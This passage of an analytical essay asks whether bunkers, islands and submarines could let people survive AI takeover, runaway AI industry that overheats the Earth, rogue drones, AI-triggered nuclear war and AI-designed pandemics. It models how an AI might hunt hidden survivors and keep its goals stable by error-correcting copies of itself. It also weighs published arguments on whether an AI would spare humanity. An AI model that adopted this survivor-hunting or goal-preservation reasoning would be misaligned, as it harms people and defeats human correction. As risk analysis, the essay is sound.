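|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 95% |
| 5 years | 40% | 78% |
| 10 years | 37% | 61% |
| 50 years | 37% | 8% |
| 100 years | 37% | 0.7% |

For the first 20 years, people facing the hunt are more likely to be alive. After that they are less likely to be, and their chance of survival keeps falling towards zero.

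Supplies help against a fading hazard because they let people stay inside during the worst of it. Suppose the hazard is ten times as dangerous outside the refuge as inside. Somebody who stays outside from the start has about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for good. One year of supplies raises the chance to 0.2%, five years to 18%, and ten years to 35%. Supplies beyond ten years hardly help, because the danger is nearly over by then.

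If the hazard stays constant, supplies can delay a group's death but cannot last until it is safe to come out. With a hazard rate of 5% a year inside the bunker and 50% outside, a group with five years of supplies survives for about six years on average, and one with ten years of supplies for about nine.

Some blind hazards also fade slowly. According to Beckstead, cobalt-60, the material a cobalt bomb would spread, has a half-life of 5.26 years, so its radiation would take more than fifty years to fall by a factor of a thousand. The submarine paper accepts that refuges would be no use if the biosphere took more than 10 to 50 years to recover. But radioactive material decays at a fixed rate whatever people do, so builders can calculate in advance how much food they would need.

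Adding refuges does not help much against a constant hazard, even if their fates are independent. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, it would take about 100 refuges to have an even chance that at least one is left after a century, and about 15,000 for the same chance after two centuries. Residents could, on average, replace the losses if each refuge founded a new one every 20 years, but they would have to dig the new sites while the AI was looking for them.

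The weakest assumption in these figures is that every refuge faces the same 5% risk each year. Suppose that half of them face 10% a year and the AI cannot detect the other half. The average risk still starts at 5%, but the AI destroys only the detectable refuges, so just over half of all refuges remain after a century instead of 0.7%. Anyone who is unsure whether a refuge can be undetectable should therefore estimate a much higher chance of long survival than a constant average rate implies. However, the refuges that are hardest to detect have no reactor or farm, so they are among the first to run out of supplies.

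### The problem of coming out

Such a refuge could have room for decades of food. Dry rice for 150 people for 50 years would weigh about 1,640 tonnes and fill roughly a quarter of the 8,000-cubic-metre chamber considered earlier. The residents would need other food to avoid scurvy, and even well-sealed rice may not stay edible for that long. Air is a bigger problem. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so a 50-year supply would weigh about 2,300 tonnes. Without machinery to recycle their air, the residents would have to draw it from outside and vent what they exhale.

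Someone who entered a refuge at 25 would be 75 after 50 years. Most of the people who had to restart agriculture would be the original occupants' children and grandchildren, who would never have seen a field.

Sooner or later the people in a refuge would have to farm on the surface. If each person needs 0.3 hectares, 150 people must clear 45 hectares of land. In a satellite image with pixels 10 metres across, about the resolution of free public images today, those fields would fill 4,500 pixels. A crop takes months to ripen, so an AI that photographed the Earth's land once a month would see the fields before the first harvest. Power lines, smoke and warm buildings would make the settlement easier to detect. If the population grew by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years, and so would the land it needed.

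Searching for sealed chambers under rock may be slow or even hopeless, but the AI can wait for the residents to reveal themselves when they come out to grow food. By then they will have no stores left to retreat to. People sheltering from fallout don't face this problem, because planting crops does not make fallout worse.

People who don't depend on stores avoid part of this problem. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, note that birds, fish and other sea life on remote islands might feed a small group indefinitely. They also think a hostile AI might not find such groups worth hunting at first, though that could change over time. A group that lived on seabirds and cleared no land would be harder to notice than farmers. It would also have to keep living that way, which would defeat the purpose of a refuge.

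Remote islands are also obvious places to look. Germany used some as secret bases during the Second World War, and Turchin and Green report that the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, to look for Germans hiding there. Submarines have the same problem because their crews would eventually need somewhere to dock. The submarine paper proposes giving each vessel its own "port island" with docks, stores and fertile land. This would help greatly after a pandemic, but an AI that found the plans could wait at the island for the submarine to arrive.

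The residents would also find it hard to tell when the danger had passed. A radiation meter can show that fallout has decayed. No instrument can show that an AI has stopped looking, because an empty valley looks the same whether the AI has gone or is busy somewhere else. Suppose the residents think there is a 20% chance that it has gone, and that if it is still there, they have an 80% chance of seeing no sign of it for five years. After five quiet years, the chance that it has gone rises only to

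0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%

They could send scouts to learn more, but the AI might follow the scouts home.

### Why an AI might keep its goals for centuries

The hazard is constant only if the AI remains dangerous for decades or centuries. Human regimes rarely stay the same for that long, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. A digital agent need not die of old age, and it can make exact copies of itself. Bostrom argues that preserving its current goals is an instrumental goal for such an agent, because it will probably fail to achieve them if they change, so it has a reason to copy itself exactly.

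Copies can also correct one another's errors. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of the data that determines its goals, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year the AI compares them and restores whatever version the majority agree on. The system fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a chance of about

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

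Over a thousand years this adds up to a 26% chance of failure. With nine copies, at least five would have to go wrong together, and the chance of failure over a million years is about 1%. More frequent comparisons would lower this chance further.

This calculation, like the one for 20 refuges, assumes that failures are independent. Random damage to storage probably is independent if the copies are far apart, but a flaw in the software that compares them can affect them all, as can a mistaken change that the AI deliberately applies to every copy. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes even though they worked separately, and identical copies of one AI would have even more in common.

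Preserving data is also easier than preserving what an agent does with it. Whatever goals today's AI systems have are spread through the billions of numbers that make up their networks. Copying the numbers preserves the goals, but an AI that keeps learning has to change the numbers, and its goals may change as a result. It could keep an old version of itself and ask that version to judge its plans. After a few centuries, though, the plans might involve things the old version had no concept of, and its judgments might be of little use.

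An AI could use digital copying to keep its goals for a very long time, but a particular AI might not take the care this requires, or might not have had stable goals to begin with.

### What could end the threat

Stores would be very useful against a threat that runs down. Turchin and Green describe one much simpler than a superintelligence, an army of drones that receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus and starts attacking everyone. People on an island without robots could wait until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel and ammunition. A superintelligence that could not yet make its own chips, power stations and replacement robots might also collapse within a few years as its machines broke down, but one that could make them would not run down in this way.

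The AI's goals might change, either through the failures just described or on purpose. It might agree to alter them as part of a bargain with a rival, much as the two AIs in *AI 2027* settle their differences by designing a joint successor. The change would help people in hiding only if it removed the AI's reason to kill them, which could happen without the AI coming to care about humans. An AI that became less concerned about remote risks, for example, might stop spending resources on hunting for survivors. But a random change could as easily leave the motive in place, because many different goals give an AI some reason to remove potential rivals.

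Conflict between AIs might also end the threat. Two AIs could destroy each other's industry and leave neither able to continue the search, though the fighting might also badly damage the surface. If one won, it would have new evidence that rivals are dangerous.

Finally, the AI might move its main operations off the Earth, since most of the energy and matter in the solar system is elsewhere. It would still have little reason to abandon the planet completely, because Earth is the one place known to have produced an intelligent species, and a few satellites and a stock of weapons would be enough to guard it. Survivors would be safe only if the AI left nothing behind, or if the systems it left eventually failed.

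Nobody has data on how likely any of these endings is. Their effect on refuges can still be worked out, because the threat and the refuge are in a race to see which ends first. Let m be the chance per year that the threat ends and h the chance per year that the AI destroys the refuge, both constant. If supplies never run out, the chance that the refuge outlasts the threat is

m / (m + h)

With supplies for T years, it falls to

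(m / (m + h)) × (1 − exp(−(m + h)T))

If h is again 5% and m is 1%, the threat lasts a century on average, and a refuge with unlimited supplies has a 17% chance of outlasting it. The chance is 16% with supplies for 50 years and 4% with supplies for five. If the threat instead lasts a thousand years on average, even unlimited supplies give only a 2% chance.

Modest refuges do better if the AI is most likely to fail early, while its industry is still fragile. If m is 10% a year for the first five years and 0.1% a year after that, a refuge with five years of supplies has a 35% chance of outlasting the threat. Unlimited supplies would add less than one percentage point.

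## How industrial growth could kill people it never looks for

All of these odds assume that the surface stays habitable. An AI that never searched for anyone could still make it uninhabitable by building too much. RAND's researchers called extreme heating a true extinction threat but could not say how an AI would cause it. Industrial growth is one way, as MIRI thinks an AI with self-replicating machinery could expand so fast that its heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

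### Heating the planet

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much, so industrial heat would match absorbed sunlight after energy use doubled 12 to 13 times.

The Earth would then warm until it radiated twice as much energy into space as it does now. The power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so

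T = T₀ × (1 + Q/A)^(1/4)

Here T₀ is the temperature in kelvin without any industry, Q is the industrial heat and A is the absorbed sunlight. The Earth radiates about as much heat as a black body at 255 K (−18°C), which is called its effective temperature. When Q equals A, this rises by 19%, or about 48°C. The surface is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat. If its temperature in kelvin also rose by 19%, the average would go from about 15°C to nearly 70°C. Balbi and Lingam (2024) apply the same formula to the surface in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, and say it probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere.

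People would be in serious trouble much earlier. Balbi and Lingam take three warming thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might collapse global biodiversity, warming of 12°C could make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals, and warming of about 42°C could cause the planet to start losing its water. The table shows how much energy use would have to grow to reach each threshold, and how long that would take at two steady growth rates. The slower rate is the world average from 1964 to 2024, and the faster one is the recent growth in AI's demand for power.

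| Surface warming | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at 2.1% a year | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 520 times | 9.0 | 290 | 42 |
| 12°C | 1,070 times | 10.1 | 330 | 47 |
| 42°C | 4,400 times | 12.1 | 390 | 56 |
| 54°C (industry matches sunlight) | 6,050 times | 12.6 | 410 | 58 |
| 85°C (the surface reaches 100°C) | 11,000 times | 13.4 | 430 | 62 |

At the slower rate, this worry is old and unrelated to AI. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) warned that waste heat could warm the Earth by about 3°C within a few hundred years, even if people stopped emitting greenhouse gases.

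Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. Their figure is slightly higher than the one in the table because they start from the effective temperature instead of the surface temperature. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that people would have less than 67 years, since the heat would kill them well before the surface boiled. However, Nachtrieb and Smith apply AI's growth rate to the whole world's energy use. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from that share alone would add at least 28 years.

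A robot economy that doubled every year, as in *AI 2027*, would pass 12°C of warming in about ten years. To do so in MIRI's "few months", industry would have to fit nine doublings into about three months, or one every ten days. Algae can grow faster, so physics doesn't forbid it, but no factory has come close to copying itself that quickly. The oceans would also delay the warming. If industry gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and all of it went into the top 75 metres of the sea, that layer would warm by about 1°C every 11 days. A few months is therefore close to the shortest time in which waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable.

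### Why a deep bunker overheats

Rock would protect a deep bunker at first, because heat from the surface would take decades to reach it. The residents' own heat would be a more urgent problem. Body heat would warm the walls of the 150-person chamber by 30°C, with more than half of that rise in the first five years, so the residents would have to send their heat outside. But heat flows by itself only from warmer places to cooler ones, so if the air outside were at 70°C, opening a vent would let heat in.

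A heat pump can push heat the other way, as an air conditioner does, but it needs power. The least it can use is

W = H × (T_out − T_in)/T_in

where H is the heat it has to remove and the temperatures are in kelvin. To keep the chamber at 25°C while removing 15 kilowatts of body heat, it needs at least 2.3 kilowatts. A real machine might need several times as much, and an indoor farm would raise even the theoretical minimum to about 230 kilowatts.

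A cooled bunker is possible in principle, but it would need a reliable power source and could never let its cooling fail for long. A refuge with no reactor and no farm would be the hardest to find, but it would also be one of the first to overheat. The residents couldn't wait for the surface to cool, because it would stay hot as long as the AI's industry kept running. A submarine might do better for a while, since the deep ocean mixes slowly and would stay cold for centuries, but its crew would still run out of food.

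### Taking the sunlight or the ground

An AI that ran on solar power would heat the Earth less. Balbi and Lingam show that perfectly black panels add only the heat from light that the Earth would otherwise reflect, or about 30% of the power they collect. According to Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering the planet with these panels would warm the surface by about 27°C. It would also leave no light for crops, so people outside would starve even if they could survive the heat.

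The AI could collect far more energy in space. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and so most of the nearby material and energy for building computers. The usual proposal for capturing the Sun's energy is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors in orbit around it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun this way.

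Whether the Earth would freeze depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. Collectors that absorb the Sun's entire output must shed nearly all of that energy or they will overheat. If they orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does and radiate evenly in all directions, the Earth receives about as much energy as before, but as infrared, which plants cannot use. The Earth would freeze only if the swarm directed its heat elsewhere. People in a bunker would cope better with cold than with heat, because deep rock is warm and their body heat would help. But they could not grow food on the surface whether or not the Earth froze.

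An AI might also use the Earth itself as raw material. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. An industry that used only as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would need more than 50 million years to do this. This danger would therefore come late, after the AI had captured much of the Sun's output, but no refuge on the planet could survive it.

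### Whether the growth would continue

According to Balbi and Lingam's figures, world energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, or fewer than five doublings. The heat argument depends on about ten more doublings, and several things could prevent them.

A shortage of fuel could limit this growth. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates of the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about a thousand years of supply at today's rate of use. At a rate equal to the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they would last two months. Carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels would also become a problem before waste heat did. Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 for the greenhouse effect that people have added. To keep expanding its industry on Earth, an AI would need fusion, and no fusion plant supplies the public with electricity yet. If the AI could build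 such plants, the deuterium in seawater could power an industry using as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun for about four million years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also list things that could slow AI's growth today, such as expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of human-written text for training. Most of these affect companies that need to make a profit, and would hardly matter to an AI that owned everything.

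Moving industry into space would do more to protect people on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith note that companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, though Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which could benefit from this. The AI would have good reason to move there, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth. But rising heat on Earth would give it little reason to leave early. A power station with steam at 800 K can convert at most 64% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 15°C, and 62.5% when they are 12°C warmer. Warming that killed people across large parts of the world would therefore only slightly reduce the efficiency of the AI's power stations.

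Finally, an AI might not want to grow this much. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that AI companies would not be satisfied with such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a servant that wasn't lazy. This argument is reasonable while companies are still competing, but it is weaker after a full takeover, because an AI with modest aims could then stop anyone from building a more ambitious one.

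### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson swarm for sunlight to reach us would lose that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Sustaining only the people would take even less energy. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

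Sparing people would also delay the AI, since it would have to build more slowly or move its industry into space sooner. In a comment replying to Soares, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, similarly estimates that the delay is probably under a month and the loss of resources well below a billionth.

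A month's delay matters little because the universe changes slowly. As space expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can collect fewer of them. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is about one part in 170 billion of the universe's age.

An AI with a rival would give up much more by pausing to protect the Earth. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month, and one pauses for a month while the other keeps growing. The AI that paused would then have a third of all industry instead of half. It would have given up a sixth of everything to spare us, while an AI without a rival would have given up less than a billionth. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could agree to pause together, but only if at least one of them cared enough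 about people to propose it.

An impatient AI would also lose more by delaying its growth to keep people alive. Greenblatt says slight concern for humans might not be enough to save them if a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose about 800 times that much. As the earlier calculations showed, the same impatience could lead an AI to put off hunting for survivors, but it also makes the AI more likely to ruin their habitat.

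### Whether a low price is enough

Yudkowsky answers that a low price doesn't give anyone a reason to pay. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he doesn't because he has no interest in doing so. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that. An AI that cared nothing for humans would take the last two-billionth of the sunlight because having it is slightly better than not having it.

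Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which people sometimes cite to argue that an AI would trade with us, doesn't rule out the AI taking our resources instead. In Yudkowsky's example, a country that is better than another at making both hot dogs and buns still cuts its work from 26 hours to 25 by trading some of its buns for the other's hot dogs. He points out that the law assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't imply that the stronger country gains more from trading than from taking the weaker one's land. An AI could probably get more from the sunlight that falls on a farm than from anything the farmer could offer in exchange.

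This rebuts the view that the size of the solar system makes us safe, but it does not rebut Christiano's argument. He argues that the AI might well care about people a little, and that this could be enough because sparing them would take so small a share of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano says most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of things, including the environment and respect for gods they don't believe in. Because training is messy, he doubts that anyone can be confident it would leave an AI with no concern at all for the civilisation that made it.

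Greenblatt also thinks the AI could have selfish reasons to spare us. People elsewhere in the universe who kept control of their AIs might run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward it if it treats its humans well. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might use a billionth of its resources to treat humans well in case it was. He adds that the AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive.

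Soares replies that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expects that it would build an improved version of us and let the original humans die. He finds it plausible that aliens would buy records of our brains, but does not count this as survival. He has tried to follow one of the arguments for cooperation with distant strangers and calls it "mumbojumbo", but admits he hasn't thought much about these questions.

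Soares and Yudkowsky claim that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, and Greenblatt agrees, provided the AI has full control. One reply to a forum copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* also starts by accepting this. They disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI that has taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that something like rivalry, impatience or a mistake would make that motive useless. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (85% × 80%). After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15%, and the chance of extinction from all causes at 25%. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument put the chance that the AI would have any such motive at no more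 than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that humans are spared for this reason from about 70% to 12%. Nobody has evidence that could settle which estimate is closer, and Greenblatt calls his notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

### What sparing the Earth means for refuges

Refuges add little protection whichever side of this debate is right. If the AI is indifferent to people and keeps expanding its industry, the surface becomes uninhabitable and people in bunkers die after everyone else. If the AI cares enough to keep the planet habitable, people can live on it without a bunker. Christiano's arguments give reason to hope that people survive, but they apply equally to people in bunkers and people in ordinary houses.

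Hiding could even be a disadvantage. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only slight concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them alive in a shelter of its own, because this would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. It could gather the people it knew about before the heat became deadly. A group in a secret mine would be left behind unless the AI was willing to search for people to rescue.

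A refuge could make a difference if most people died, the AI did not pursue the rest, and the surface stayed habitable or recovered. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The remaining 10 percentage points include some cases where a refuge could help. The AI might, for example, overheat the Earth and then move its factories into space. The surface would then slowly cool, and people underground with several decades of supplies could survive until it was habitable again.

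For waste heat, though, that outcome requires the growth to stop within a narrow range. Two doublings would raise the warming from 12°C, which would make large regions deadly, to 42°C, at which the planet could begin to lose its water. If industry doubled every year, that would take two years. An AI that cared about people would probably have stopped before it killed billions of them, so something else would have to stop the growth within that range.

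Refuges could help more against deaths during the takeover itself. An AI might release a disease to break human resistance, then lose interest in the survivors. Greenblatt guesses that, if industry doesn't kill everyone, the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. A sealed bunker with a few years of food could save its residents from the disease. But if three-quarters of humanity also survived, those residents wouldn't be needed to restart civilisation, and the AI would still decide how much the survivors could rebuild.

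## AI accidents and AI-driven wars in which refuges could help

An AI in full control could undo whatever survivors built. But many other AI disasters would leave nobody in control, so people who survived them could rebuild. In some of these disasters, the danger would end within a few months or years.

### Sorting the disasters

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe several dozen ways that AI could kill everyone or end civilisation. They sort them by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. The levels of power run from narrow AI, which is good only at particular tasks, through "young" AI, slightly above human level, to "mature" AI that rules the Earth. The harm could come from human error, malice or greed, from the AI's own goals, from a clash between several parties, or without anyone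 deciding on it.

Refuges look most useful against disasters involving narrow AI, such as accidents in critical infrastructure, a wrong command to an army of robots, or the misuse of AI in biotechnology. None of these would leave behind an agent trying to kill the survivors. But narrow AI could also support a worldwide surveillance state or slowly push people out of the economy, and a refuge would offer little protection against either.

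It is harder to judge whether refuges would help against a young AI. Around 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about a hundred teams were trying to build general AI and that all would succeed within two years of each other. If they succeeded at regular intervals, the typical gap would be about a week. The number of teams and the even spacing are guesses, so the week only illustrates how rushed the first AI might be. An AI with such a short lead might start a nuclear war or release a disease to stop its rivals, because it would have no time to find a subtler method. People in a refuge might survive the attack, but they would then face the same AI unless the attack had also destroyed the power stations it ran on.

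Refuges have little hope of protecting people from a mature AI unless it stops working. Turchin and Denkenberger consider that it might stop because of a software fault, because it had finished its task, or because it had concluded that its goals were arbitrary. They think this is improbable. If it happened, everything the AI ran would stop too, although military drones might carry on unsupervised. People with a few years of food would then have an advantage over people who had relied on the AI for theirs.

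*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and gives one story for each of five categories. The last column of the table is an inference from those stories.

| Who intends to kill | How people die | What a refuge's residents would face afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots dominate the economy and replace farmland with solar panels | A machine economy that does not end |
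| States | Automated drone forces escalate a conflict into a world war | Drones that may still be fighting |
| Companies | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease | The disease, and the company's vaccinated staff |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses a global attack in a simulated world, then carries it out | Whatever weapon the group used |
| An AI | Two AIs win a war, build an economy without people, and harvest all living things | An AI in full control |

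Whether a refuge would help depends more on whether the thing that did the killing can keep itself going than on whether anyone intended the killing. Nobody in the first story sets out to kill humanity, but its survivors can never return to farming. The company's attack is deliberate, but it is over within months.

### Robots that attack until they run down

In Turchin and Green's scenario of an army of infected drones, islanders could survive by waiting for the drones to run down. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* describes a larger version, in which a computer virus with some elements of AI infects billions of networked machines, including self-driving cars and household robots, and makes them attack people. That attack would also end once energy and manufacturing failed.

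Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a virus confined to one kind of machine could cause extinction. They think the virus might adapt itself to each kind and use convincing emails to trick people into installing it. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare for them, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. The worst case is therefore a sudden attack on nearly all machines at once.

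The robots would soon be short of power, because they would be attacking the people who run the power stations. Solar-powered drones would last longer, but nobody would repair them. Suppose the virus infects a billion robots and half of those still working break down every three months. About 62 million would be left after a year, or one for every 2.4 square kilometres of land. After five years there would be about a thousand, or one for every 156,000 square kilometres. A refuge with five years of supplies, roughly what a converted submarine could carry by weight, would outlast almost all of them.

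The refuge would not need to be very strong, since a household robot cannot open a blast door and the virus would not invent better tools. The refuge's own equipment could be a greater danger, because the virus might also infect any networked computers that controlled the locks and air pumps. Turchin and Green count a submarine's isolation from computer networks as an advantage and advise limiting its internet connection. A refuge close to a nuclear plant, spent fuel store or dam could be at risk long after the last robot had stopped, because these sites become dangerous without constant maintenance.

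This case probably leans towards underkill, because robots would be most common in rich cities and many villages would have few or none. For people in refuges to be the only survivors, machines would have to be almost everywhere that people were. It is just as important that the attack eventually runs down. A virus that could operate mines, power stations and robot factories would meet RAND's requirement that an AI keep going without people, and five years of food would no longer be enough.

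### A nuclear war that AI starts or worsens

Nuclear forces already rely heavily on automation, because a country under attack has only minutes to respond. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that computer mistakes have caused many recorded near misses, and quick human intervention prevented war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. An AI in his place might have passed the warning on. An AI that planned strategy might also conclude that a first strike was the best way to win.

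Critch and Tsimerman describe how automation could turn a small clash into a world war. Governments try to look tough by programming "red lines" into their drone fleets. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones counterattack without waiting for orders and cross a more serious one. Trying to stop the escalation would make leaders look weak to their own voters. The scenario involves drones, not nuclear weapons, but the same process could draw in nuclear-armed states.

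RAND's doubt that an AI could start a nuclear war depends on today's launch safeguards, which governments could weaken. This doubt is an expert judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody can measure how much AI adds to the risk.

Even a full-scale nuclear exchange would leave most people alive at first. Beckstead cites a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which estimated that an all-out war would kill 35% to 77% of Americans and 20% to 40% of people in the Soviet Union within 30 days. At the time, that would have been roughly 130 to 280 million people, or 3% to 6% of humanity. A refuge far from any target would need to keep out fallout for a few weeks, and then have enough food for the years in which soot blocked the sunlight and harvests failed.

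A refuge could not add much to the world's food supply, but it might protect a share of it. Suppose the world has enough food to feed 8 billion people for six months and no harvest comes for five years. Everyone starves if the food is shared equally, but 800 million people survive if they get all of it. Beckstead says that fighting, or pressure to share equally, could prevent those 800 million from keeping the food, and that a secret and well-stocked refuge might escape both threats, but so could an armed group that seized a grain store. He also thinks extinction from famine may be very unlikely, since humans survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago.

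Secrecy is more useful here than against a superintelligence, because the people looking for a refuge are hungry and have no means of searching the whole planet. How long a refuge must last depends on how the war ends. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the drones can keep fighting as the people who sent them die, so the residents would have to wait until the drones had broken down and crops could grow. If superintelligent AIs fought the war and one of them won, the residents would come out to find that it had taken over completely.

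### A pandemic designed with AI's help

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about a robotics company, the company fears an attack by governments. It secretly develops a disease and a vaccine for its own staff, hoping to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most people die within months. Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a "multipandemic", in which someone uses AI to design several diseases and releases them together. Doctors would find this especially hard to handle because each disease would need a separate treatment, but a sealed refuge would protect people from several diseases as well as from one.

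Concern about AI-assisted biological attacks has become mainstream. Critch and Tsimerman cite the 2025 international report on AI safety by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which covers AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks, and an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton named engineered pandemics among his concerns. RAND could not rule out extinction by an engineered disease. This evidence is reason to take the threat seriously, but it does not show how much an AI would help an attacker who also had to do the laboratory work.

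A refuge must be sealed before the disease gets in, which may be before anyone knows about it. Suppose a disease spreads for 60 days before doctors notice. If all the residents of Jebari's underground site are replaced once a year, there is a 16% chance that a changeover falls within those 60 days. If a twelfth of them were replaced every month, at least one new group would certainly arrive in that time and could bring the disease with it, so an annual changeover is safer. Newcomers could also quarantine in a separate chamber for more than 60 days first, as long as any infection would show by then.

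The residents would need to stay inside until the disease had no one left to infect. If it lived only in humans, a year or two of food might be enough. If it survived in animals, the residents would need a treatment or vaccine before they could leave. Turchin and Green also warn that meeting other survivors could be risky after a biological disaster. In the case where a company caused the disaster, those survivors might include its vaccinated staff.

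Attackers who wanted nobody to survive could plan for refuges. The group in Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals practises in a simulated world until it has solved the problems it might face, and a famous bunker could be one of them. But such a group has far less time and far fewer resources than a superintelligence. If its disease killed its own members, the group could not make a second attempt on a refuge it had missed.

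### How often a refuge would decide the outcome

Beckstead doubted that even an engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb would leave only people in refuges alive. A disease would have to reach the hundred or more largely uncontacted peoples, which he thought would take a special effort. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a cobalt bomb. Britain's one known experiment with the idea failed, and a 1950 analysis doubted that the radioactive material would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

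Turchin and Green reply that new technology could make both dangers much more likely within 20 years of their 2017 paper. They point to multipandemics, wars that target nuclear power stations, and a Russian nuclear torpedo project that they describe as a return to the cobalt bomb. A submarine would be a good refuge in the two nuclear cases because seawater dilutes radioactive material. They say the oceans have 400 times the mass of the atmosphere. The ratio is closer to 270, but this makes little difference to the argument.

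Turchin and Green's reply mostly concerns how likely these weapons are, whereas much of Beckstead's doubt concerns who would survive them. Suppose an engineered disease gives each of a hundred isolated peoples only a 5% chance of survival. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A refuge would then prevent extinction in at most 0.6% of such pandemics, however common they became. That share would be much higher if an attacker deliberately infected every isolated group, because the groups' fates would no longer be independent.

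Refuges could still affect whether the survivors rebuild an industrial civilisation. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that modern technology grew out of a particular scientific and industrial culture in Europe and might never have appeared elsewhere. If Mokyr is right, engineers in a refuge might rebuild industry when isolated peoples would not. Beckstead considers this perhaps the most plausible way for a refuge to matter after intense destruction, though he notes that even people from that culture might fail.

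Rebuilding would also be slow. Turchin and Green think the crew of one submarine could found a society of a million people in nearly 300 years at best. That would require a population of 155 to grow by about 2.9% a year. At 2% a year, it would take about 440 years. The US Navy did not allow women to serve on submarines until 2010, so the proposal depends on changing the crews before a disaster.

The two sides agree most about disasters that leave many scattered survivors. Turchin and Green note that a catastrophe killing 999 people in every 1,000 would still leave millions alive on land. They think a submarine could help these people communicate and coordinate. Beckstead agrees that coordination may be a refuge's best contribution after a social collapse, because one site could combine food, tools and useful skills while other survivors had only some of them. But he suspects that ordinary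 biosecurity and nuclear security would do more good.

Turchin and Green also use asteroids to estimate roughly how often a disaster falls between underkill and overkill. Asteroids 10 km across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 km across, and asteroids 100 km across are 30 times rarer again. If refuges make the difference only for the middle size, they matter in about 3% of impacts, while about 97% are too mild and 0.1% too destructive. Turchin and Green call this an imperfect guide. It is particularly poor for weapons, because someone who designs a disease can aim for the most destructive result, whereas an asteroid's size is a matter of chance.

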